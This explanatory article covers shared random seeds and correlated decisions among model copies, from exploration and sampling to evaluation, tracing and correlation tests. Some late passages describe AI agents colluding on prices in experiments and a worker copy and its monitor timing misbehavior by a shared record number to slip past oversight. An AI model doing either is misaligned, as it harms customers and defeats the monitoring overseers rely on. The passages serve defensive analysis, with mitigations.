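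In a harder test, 10,000 learners looked for the best ten-step path through a random network of 100 points. Compared with seed sampling, total regret was 49.9 percent higher with the deterministic method and 191 percent higher when learners made new guesses at every step. Giving the whole group a single seed would have recreated the deterministic method's problem, because learners with the same seed and data form the same guess.

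Later work extends the idea to larger problems. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) combines seed sampling with randomized estimates of each action's value, since a table of every possible situation would be impractical. *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that pool their experience and add random noise to the recorded rewards. It proves a bound on each learner's regret that falls in proportion to 1/√N for N learners, so having four times as many learners halves the bound. The algorithm keeps only the latest round of data, which over 100 rounds cuts storage by a factor of 100 but makes the bound ten times as high.

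### Exploring at the same time

In *Emergent Correlated Equilibrium through Synchronized Exploration*, Beliaev, Wang and colleagues have learners share the timing of their exploration. Two learners repeatedly play Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, and a mediator sends them private recommendations with the best weights. Each learner usually takes the action it rates highest, but with probability ε it explores by acting at random. If ε is 0.1, each learner explores in 10 percent of rounds. Both explore in the same round 1 percent of the time if they decide independently, and 10 percent of the time if one shared draw decides for both.

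With the shared draw, the learners reached the correlated equilibrium, where each averages 5.25 points. With independent exploration, the same algorithm settled on a pure equilibrium, where one learner always goes straight and the pair averages 4.5 points each. Beliaev and colleagues explain that exploring together makes the learners more likely to try the right combination of actions.

Another possible reason, based on the payoffs, is less reassuring. A learner that explores only when its partner does will test its alternatives only against a partner acting at random, so it estimates the value of going straight as (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. This estimate can lead the learner that gets 2 in the pure equilibrium to stop swerving, even though going straight against its usual partner would earn 0. The same error could make two learners that always swerve look stable, because each gets 6 and estimates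 that going straight would earn 3.5, but a learner that went straight alone would get 7. A developer who uses this method should therefore test what each learner could gain by changing its behavior alone.

The method failed in a more complex game, in which two children on a grid have to walk to their grandmother's house before they can eat cookies. Both learners ignored the recommendations, because following one helps a learner only if the other is already following its own.

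### Dividing work between coding agents

Language model agents can also all end up exploring the same place. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a 2026 project at Anthropic in which 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked on copies of one codebase and merged their changes. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file naming it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software made the second pick another.

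Running agents in parallel worked while the test suite had many separate failures, since each agent could take a different one. Later, each agent worked on getting a different small program to compile. But when the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, they had one very large task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this with a new test tool that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the tool could pass some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time.

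Suppose that many files are faulty, that every build stops at the first faulty file it reaches, and that Claude's compiler handles a random tenth of the files for each agent. Two agents then hit the same bug about 5 percent of the time, instead of every time. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs, so about six pairs would still collide, and the agents would still need a way to claim tasks. If every agent's tool used the same seed, all the agents would get the same files and hit the same bug.

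A shared seed and role indices could remove the collisions by giving each agent its own sixteenth of the files. But some bugs appear only when Claude's compiler handles two particular files together, and a fixed division would never test a pair split between two agents. Carlini still had to search for such pairs after the agents had fixed the bugs in single files.

The project's quick tests resemble seed sampling. Each agent could run a random 1 or 10 percent of the tests. Samples differed between agents, but each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so it could compare results on the same tests and tell whether its latest change had broken something. Sixteen fixed samples of 10 percent would cover about 81 percent of the tests, so a team that relied on them would occasionally need new samples to cover the rest.

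The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux 6.9, at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini gives no figure for how much the random subsets sped up the work.

### Getting varied answers

When a developer asks several copies for candidate answers, independent draws often produce duplicates. *Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022) avoids many of these by extending the inverse sampler from single tokens to whole texts. As before, the possible first tokens divide the line from 0 to 1 into stretches. The possible second tokens divide each stretch again, and so on, until every possible text has a stretch as long as its probability. If "red" covers 0 to 0.5 and the next word is "wine" with probability 0.6 or "car" with probability 0.4, then "red wine" covers 0 to 0.3 and "red car" covers 0.3 to 0.5. A single number, called a code, therefore picks out an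 entire text.

The copies share one random number b between 0 and 1. With N copies, copy i uses the code b + i/N, and subtracts 1 if the result is above 1. Each code is uniformly random on its own, so each copy's answers follow the model's usual probabilities. Together, though, the codes are evenly spaced. An opening with probability 0.3 will appear in exactly three of ten texts, whereas ten independent draws include it exactly three times in only 27 percent of cases. (The paper's main definition spaces the codes 1/(N + 1) apart, which leaves one wider gap, so an opening can appear once less often than the paper's stated minimum.)

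This makes the copies' choices negatively correlated, which helps in spreading games. Suppose that four copies should participate at a rate of 1/3, and that each gives its answer as the first token, choosing to participate with probability 1/3. Either one or two of them then participate, and the expected loss is 1/72, or about 0.014. With independent draws, the expected loss is four times as large.

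The spacing mainly affects the beginning of the texts. With 16 copies, at most one will write any given opening with a probability below 1/16. After such an opening, the copies' choices are probably spread little better than independent draws, so the method should do less to balance decisions that follow a long chain of reasoning.

Vilnis and colleagues tested the method on English-to-French translation with a small model. They scored each translation by its overlap with a reference translation, on a scale called BLEU that runs from 0 to 100, and kept the best of each batch:

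| Translations per sentence | Independent draws | Arithmetic sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.74 | 43.20 | 44.15 |
| 10 | 45.90 | 46.62 | 47.00 |
| 20 | 48.68 | 49.39 | 49.94 |

Beam search is a slower method that compares all the partial translations after every token. Arithmetic sampling achieved about a third to two-thirds of beam search's advantage over independent sampling, without any communication between copies after the start. These gains apply to the best translation in each batch, which the researchers picked using a reference translation. The average translation didn't improve much, and in theory it shouldn't, because each copy's probabilities stay the same.

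Even spacing also makes averages more reliable. In tests with about 16 samples per sentence, it halved the standard deviation of the model's estimated average score compared with independent draws. Independent draws would need about 64 samples to do as well.

Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024), in *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, tested arithmetic sampling on reasoning. They had models solve each school math problem several times and took the most common answer as final. The method raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. In translation, it raised a different quality score by 0.45 to 0.89 percentage points.

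### Comparing models with the same luck

If a developer tests two versions of a model by sampling, one version may score higher only because it had luckier draws. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give both models the same random numbers, so that they have the same luck. This leaves each model's expected score unchanged, and therefore also the expected difference. But it changes how much the measured difference varies. For scores X and Y on a given question,

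Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 · Cov(X, Y)

Similar models tend to be right or wrong together when they share random numbers, so their scores have positive covariance. The difference between their scores therefore varies less than it would with independent draws, where the covariance is zero.

Suppose that two models answer a true-or-false question correctly with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6. With independent draws, the variance of the difference is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. If they share the random numbers, the first model is right whenever the second is, and it is also right alone 10 percent of the time. The variance is then 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09, so the developer needs only a fifth as many samples for the same precision. (For one-word answers like these, a developer who can see the models' probabilities can skip the sampling and compare them directly.)

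The savings were smaller in practice but still large. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about computer science. With shared random numbers, they needed 40 percent fewer samples to reduce the error in the estimated difference between the models to about 0.034. The saving reached 75 percent for very similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones. The method requires no extra computation, but the tested version works only for models with the same list of tokens.

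A developer could use the same method to compare two prompts for one model. The method makes the comparison more accurate but not either score on its own, because chance affects each score as much as before.

Shared random numbers can also change a ranking based on head-to-head contests. The paper gives an example with three models and two questions, each with one good and one bad answer. A model wins a contest if it gives the good answer and its opponent gives the bad one:

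| Model | Good answer, question 1 | Good answer, question 2 | Average | Win rate, independent | Win rate, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

Model A gives the most good answers on average, but by win rate it ranks last with independent draws and first with shared ones. Independent draws turn many ties into wins for one model or the other, and a win rate counts these wins without subtracting the losses. In this example, wins minus losses would rank the models A, C, B with either kind of draw, which matches the order of their averages. A developer who ranks models by wins minus losses therefore needs shared random numbers only to reduce the number of samples needed.

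The effect also appeared with real models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge six Llama models' answers to 500 user questions. An 8-billion-parameter model tied for first place with a compressed version of itself when the models used independent random draws, but ranked first alone when they shared random numbers.

### Making the same selection in separate services

Some systems need instances to select the same cases without communicating with one another. A request to a large website may pass through many services, each of which can record its part of the work. The combined record is called a trace. Storing every trace is expensive, so each service keeps only a sample, but a trace is much less useful if only some of the services kept their parts.

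OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for such records, gives an example with three services. The front end keeps every record, the storage service keeps 1 in 10, and the busy cache service keeps 1 in 1,000. If the services chose records independently, only 1 in 10,000 traces would be complete. When they choose consistently, every trace that the cache service keeps is complete, which raises the share to 1 in 1,000 without storing more records.

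To choose consistently, the services all use one random number R, which travels with the request and has 56 bits. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, a specification still in development, has a service with sampling rate p compute the threshold

T = (1 − p) · 2⁵⁶

and keep its record if R is at least T. A service with a lower rate has a higher threshold, so the records it keeps always belong to traces that the services with higher rates also keep. The rule is the inverse sampler with two options, and it makes the services agree as often as their different rates allow.

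OpenTelemetry usually takes R from the trace's ID. GPT-6 Sol's threshold rule failed on identifiers that began with a time stamp, but OpenTelemetry uses the last 56 bits, which a web standard requires to be random in any ID that carries a special flag. If an ID isn't random enough, the system can attach a separate random number to the trace. It can also attach the same number to several traces, so that the services keep or drop them together.

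Developers can also hash the ID, which scrambles any pattern in it. OpenTelemetry decided against requiring this, because its software exists in many programming languages and every version would have to compute the same hash. A developer whose copies all run the same code doesn't have this problem.

Websites can assign users to experiments in a similar way. Each server hashes the user's ID together with the experiment's name and shows the new feature if the result is below a threshold, so a user gets the same version from every server. If two experiments each include 10 percent of users and the servers hash only the ID, both experiments include the same people. When the servers also hash the experiment's name, only about 1 percent of users are in both.

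## Testing for correlation and limiting its harm

In those systems, somebody planned the shared randomness. Copies can also share random draws by accident. A developer who wants independent choices has to test for this, because each copy looks normal when examined alone.

### A test with four conditions

The test runs pairs of instances on one decision. Each pair has the same sampler seed or different seeds, and the same prompt or different prompts, which makes four conditions. The different prompts vary only in details that shouldn't matter, such as record numbers and timestamps.

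1. Choose a decision with two outcomes, such as "retry now" or "wait".
2. Prepare a few hundred versions of the prompt.
3. Run a few hundred pairs in each condition, under normal server load, with new seeds and new versions for every pair.
4. Record how often the first copy acts (p₁), how often the second copy acts (p₂) and how often they agree.
5. Compare the agreement with the rate that independent draws would produce, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

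The third step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the copies act whenever an identifier in the prompt is low. If every pair sees the same low identifier, every copy acts, so p₁ and p₂ are both 1. The formula then predicts 100 percent agreement, which is what the developer finds, and the identifier's effect stays hidden. If each pair gets a new identifier, both copies act in some pairs and both wait in others, so the agreement is higher than the formula predicts. Reusing one seed for every pair hides the seed's effect in the same way.

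The numbers in this example are invented. Each condition has 200 pairs, and each copy acts in 60 of them, so independent draws would agree 58 percent of the time.

| Seed | Prompt | Both act | Neither acts | Only one acts | Agreement | Excess over 58% | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 57 | 137 | 6 | 97% | +39 points | 0.93 |
| Different | Same | 39 | 119 | 42 | 79% | +21 points | 0.50 |
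| Same | Different | 20 | 100 | 80 | 60% | +2 points | 0.05 |
| Different | Different | 17 | 97 | 86 | 57% | −1 point | −0.02 |

When both copies act at the same rate p, the correlation r equals the excess divided by 2p(1 − p), which is 0.42 here.

The developer can get a confidence interval for the excess by calculating 2(x − p₁)(y − p₂) for every pair, where x and y are the two copies' choices, counted as 1 for acting and 0 for not acting. The result is 0.98 if both copies act, 0.18 if neither does and −0.42 if only one does. In the second row, these values average 0.21, which is the excess, and have a standard deviation of 0.45. The standard error is 0.45/√200, or about 0.032, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 15 to 27 percentage points, and chance is a poor explanation for the excess. Because the seeds differ in this row, the cause must be something in the prompt, and the developer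 can find it by changing one field at a time.

Sharing a seed also raises r from 0.50 to 0.93 when the prompts are the same. It has little effect when the prompts differ, probably because the copies' texts diverge before the decision. An excess in the last row would suggest a common influence that the test didn't vary, such as the date, a cache that returns stored answers or code that sets its own seed.

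If copies agree often, but no more often than independent sampling would predict, the agreement comes from their policy. The independent copies in the first section that usually both picked heads are an example. New seeds won't make these copies disagree more often. The developer has to change the policy, for example by giving the copies role indices or supplying a random draw for each decision.

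A few hundred pairs can miss a weak correlation. In the third row, the interval for the excess runs from −4 to 8 points, so r could be almost 0.2. For nearly independent copies, the margin of error on r is about 2/√n for n pairs, so detecting the correlation of 0.01 that mattered for a thousand copies would take about 40,000 pairs. That would require 80,000 runs with separate pairs, but only about 4,200 with groups of 20 copies given the same prompt, because each group forms 190 pairs.

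### What the average rate can't show

Copies that act together can still have the right average rate, as the groups with a shared identifier did. The right rate also doesn't prove that their choices are unpredictable. An auditor that reviews every hundredth request has a rate of exactly 1 percent, but anyone who counts the requests can avoid review.

Copies can also be independent but predictable, if their different seeds are in a public log, or unpredictable to outsiders but not independent, if they share a secret seed. Ezaki and colleagues therefore recommend testing an agent's average rate, dependence and predictability separately.

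Overall agreement is a weak measure of correlation for rare actions, because two independent audits that each choose 1 percent of requests agree on 98 percent of all requests. A developer can learn more by running the audit twice on the same requests and counting how many of the first run's choices the second run repeats. Independent runs repeat about 1 percent of them. The developer can also look for a visible field that predicts the choices, as long as they then check the rule on new requests. Even the rate is hard to measure when choices are this rare. The GPT-6 Sol audit chose 9 of 1,008 requests, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.41 to 1.69 percent.

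Totals can also hide correlation within one copy's work. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had language models answer sets of questions 30 to 100 times each. When every answer had its own seed, Ali found no sign in any of twelve runs that particular questions were right or wrong together. In another run, all the answers in one pass through the questions shared a seed, and clear groups of questions were right or wrong together. A draw that favors the letter B at some step favors it in every question the model answers at that step, so questions whose correct answer is B tend to be right in the same passes. Questions with other correct answers tend to be wrong in those passes, so the total score can still look normal.

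### What correlated answers are worth

By the earlier variance formula, the average of n answers with correlation r has [1 + (n − 1)r]/n times the variance of a single answer. The average of m independent answers has 1/m times that variance. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of answers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten answers with r = 0.2 are equivalent to 10/2.8, or about 3.6, independent ones. Each additional answer helps less, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 5 here.

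The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes. Suppose nine copies are each right 70 percent of the time, and in a fifth of cases all nine use one shared draw, so r is 0.2. The majority is right 86 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for nine independent copies. Five independent copies would be right 84 percent of the time and seven would be right 87 percent, so the nine correlated copies perform like between five and seven independent ones, while the formula gives 3.5.

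Separate seeds reduce r only to the extent that the correlation comes from shared random draws, and much of it comes from the model itself. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. On any one question, two copies' errors were practically uncorrelated once the model's average error on that question was subtracted. But that average error was often large, and every copy shared it. Across questions, two copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.91, so thirty answers gave about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

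Both figures are correct because they measure different things. Thirty independent draws count as thirty when estimating what the model usually answers, but as hardly more than one when estimating the true number. In the median model, teams of thirty reduced a single copy's error by only 1.7 percent, whereas the reduction would have been at least 74 percent if the copies' answers had been right on average for each question. Raising the temperature changed the team's error by about 1 percent at most. Three rounds of debate brought the copies' answers much closer together but no closer to the truth.

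Using different models helps only partly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes worth only 2.2 independent ones. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The models ran at temperature 0, so a shared sampler seed can't explain the result. The panel scored 72.0 percent, and its best member scored 71.8 percent.

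*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Different instructions may not help much either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, rejects giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy as a fix. Money is better spent on a check that brings in outside information, such as running the code or looking up the source, than on a twentieth copy.

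### Four failures and their remedies

Supposedly separate runs that open with the same words or make the same odd choice may be reusing a default seed. vLLM, a widely used open-source server for language models, sets its seed to 0 unless the user changes it, according to vLLM's *Reproducibility*. Ten servers started with the default therefore begin in the same random state and might give matching answers if they receive the same requests in the same order.

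A user can also cause correlation by setting a seed to make a run repeatable. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) explains that vLLM applies one settings object to a whole batch of prompts. If that object includes a seed, every request gets the same sequence of draws. Across five models, 6 to 9 percent of the texts in such a batch opened with the same three words as another text, although their prompts differed. When each request had its own seed, at most 0.3 percent did. A test on one request can't detect this, because each text by itself follows the model's usual probabilities.

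The damage was much greater when Liu and Han trained a model on its own output and used the same seed each time. After three rounds, the share of unique four-word sequences in one model's text fell from 0.98 to 0.15. With a separate seed for each request, the share stayed above 0.99.

The remedy is to derive a different seed for each request from one recorded root seed, which keeps the whole run repeatable. Adding the copy's number to the root seed is risky because separate runs can then share seeds. Ten copies with root seed 100 use seeds 100 to 109, and a second run with root seed 101 reuses nine of them. NumPy's *Parallel Random Number Generation*, a guide from Python's main numerical library, recommends passing the copy's number and the root seed as a list, which the library hashes into one starting state. The guide estimates a probability of about 1 in 2⁸⁸ that a million streams made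 by the library's hashing method would include two identical ones.

Giving each server its own seed doesn't always prevent correlation. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, describes a repeatable mode in the training library verl that adds each server's number to a base seed. The mode also resets every request to its server's seed, so requests on the same server should all get the same random draws, as in Liu and Han's batches. Hu and colleagues recommend the mode only for debugging, testing and research.

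Seeding from the clock has a similar weakness. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) had models write code that used the current time as a seed, and warns that certain numbers may become too common when many copies run such code at once.

Copies that fail together produce long quiet periods and then many failures in one round. The developer can count the failures in each round and compare their variance with what independent copies would produce. For n copies whose failures have pairwise correlation r, the ratio is 1 + (n − 1)r, which is 2.8 for ten copies with r = 0.2. If giving the copies separate seeds brings the ratio down to about 1, the cause was shared randomness. Otherwise, the copies share a weakness or an input, and the developer needs a different kind of check. If the copies fail because they all contact one server at once, each should wait for a random time drawn from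 its own seed or use a time slot assigned by its role index.

**An opponent who learns the seed.** An opponent who does better than chance may have learned the seed. For example, a sender's bad requests might almost never reach the auditor. Using both the model and the seed, Liu and Han rebuilt the random draws and recovered 98 percent of the tokens in the original texts, including at least 97 percent of those that weren't the model's first choice. Draws from another seed recovered only 4 percent of these less likely tokens.

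A string the model invents isn't a safe secret either. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an adversary with enough access to the system or knowledge of the prompt can predict the string. For each decision, trusted code should make a fresh draw from a cryptographic random number generator and keep that draw out of logs and prompts the opponent can read. If the same request must always get the same decision, the code can hash the request's identifier with a secret key.

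When a seed reaches only some copies, the same copies are affected every time, whereas rounding differences cause occasional disagreements between any of them. Average agreement can hide this pattern. If eight of ten copies share a fair coin and the other two flip their own, agreement averaged over all pairs is still about 81 percent. A table of agreement for every pair shows which two copies are missing the seed.

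One copy without the right seed can ruin a division of roles. Suppose eight copies take their roles from a shared shuffled list, but one shuffles the list with its own seed. The other seven fill every role except the one it should have taken, so it has a seven-in-eight chance of duplicating another copy's role. Before acting, each copy should send the controlling program a short check value computed from the seed and the round number. A copy without the right seed should stop or follow a fixed fallback plan, and should never silently use a default seed.

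Copies should use separate seeds by default for voting, checking, exploring, writing training data and any other task that benefits from differences between them. A developer should share a seed only for a named decision that the copies need to coordinate, and should make the random draw in code. The main exceptions are replaying a run and comparing two models on the same random draws.

### Coordination at other people's expense

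The earlier calculation of whether a shared seed helps counted only the copies' own payoffs. Coordination that benefits the copies or their owners can hurt customers, competitors or the public.

In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) model two firms that sell the same product. Each firm uses an algorithm to predict whether a customer would pay full price, and offers a discount if not. Jo and colleagues prove that customers are worse off the more the algorithms' errors are correlated, as long as both firms do best by following their algorithms.

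For example, suppose that two firms use algorithms that each classify 80 percent of customers correctly. A customer who would pay full price still mistakenly gets a discount from a given firm 20 percent of the time. If the firms' mistakes are independent, at least one firm offers the discount 36 percent of the time. If the algorithms are identical, this falls to 20 percent. For customers who can't pay full price, the chance of at least one discount falls from 96 to 80 percent. Each firm gives as many discounts as before, so a regulator who examines one firm at a time will see no change.

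The earlier formula gives the same result when the customer's payoff replaces the copies' payoff. The customer's payoff is 1 if at least one firm offers a discount and 0 otherwise, so the bracket is 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1. Multiplying by p(1 − p) = 0.16 gives the loss of 16 percentage points.

Firms may accept less accurate predictions if these are more correlated with their rivals' predictions, because a firm that charges full price loses less business when its rival does the same. Jo and colleagues calculate one case, with customers who are very sensitive to price, in which firms earn more with identical models that are 60 percent accurate than with independent models that are 72 percent accurate. In a simulation with US census data, firms sometimes did better with a simpler, less accurate type of model because the errors of different firms' models were then more alike.

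The correlation in this study comes from similar data and models. But two firms would affect customers in the same way if they each gave discounts to a random fifth of customers, chosen by hashing customer IDs with the same seed. Jo and colleagues think firms that independently pick the best available model are unlikely to break US competition law, but they argue that deliberately choosing correlated algorithms to reduce competition can be illegal collusion. Firms that agreed to share a seed for this purpose would find the agreement even harder to explain as ordinary business.

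Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of agents ran on the same Claude model. In one, 30 agents started a software project at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents adopted the same strategy and all defected at once, which sharply lowered their rewards. Agents that shared a limited job queue flooded it with requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

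Agents that set prices for competing shops also colluded. They explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

Anthropic attributes the similar behavior to the agents' common model, context and software, and doesn't report their sampler seeds. If the policy gives "mvp-game-loop" a 60 percent probability, 18 of 30 independent agents would choose it on average. Repeating the experiment with new seeds would help show whether the policy or a shared seed caused the matches. The same name should be the most common each time if the policy is the cause, while the most common name would tend to change if the agents share a seed.

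| Result | Likeliest source | Could shared randomness also cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing algorithms misjudge the same customers | Similar data or models | Yes, if the firms draw discounts from one seed |
| 18 of 30 agents choose one branch name | Common model and prompt | Yes, but the name should change with the seed |
| All agents defect at once | Common strategy | Yes, if they draw the round from one seed |
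| Agents flood the job queue | Common policy of constant requests | It could align the requests but not explain their number |
| Agents match prices without a private channel | Public price list | Yes, but they don't need it |

Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude. Agents that can read one another's prices may still collude, even with separate seeds or a mix of models. A marketplace would have to watch for prices that stay high together and could limit what competing agents can see.

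Copies might also coordinate against the developer. Suppose a harmful action succeeds only if both the copy doing the work and the copy monitoring it misbehave, and each does so in 1 percent of cases. If they act independently, both misbehave in 1 case in 10,000. If both use the same record number to decide when to misbehave, this can rise to 1 in 100, even though each copy's own rate is unchanged. Ezaki and colleagues raise the possibility that shared identifiers could serve as such cues, but they didn't test hostile models. A developer can reduce the risk by using a different model as the monitor and by giving each copy its own random alias for a record, which trusted code converts back to the record number.
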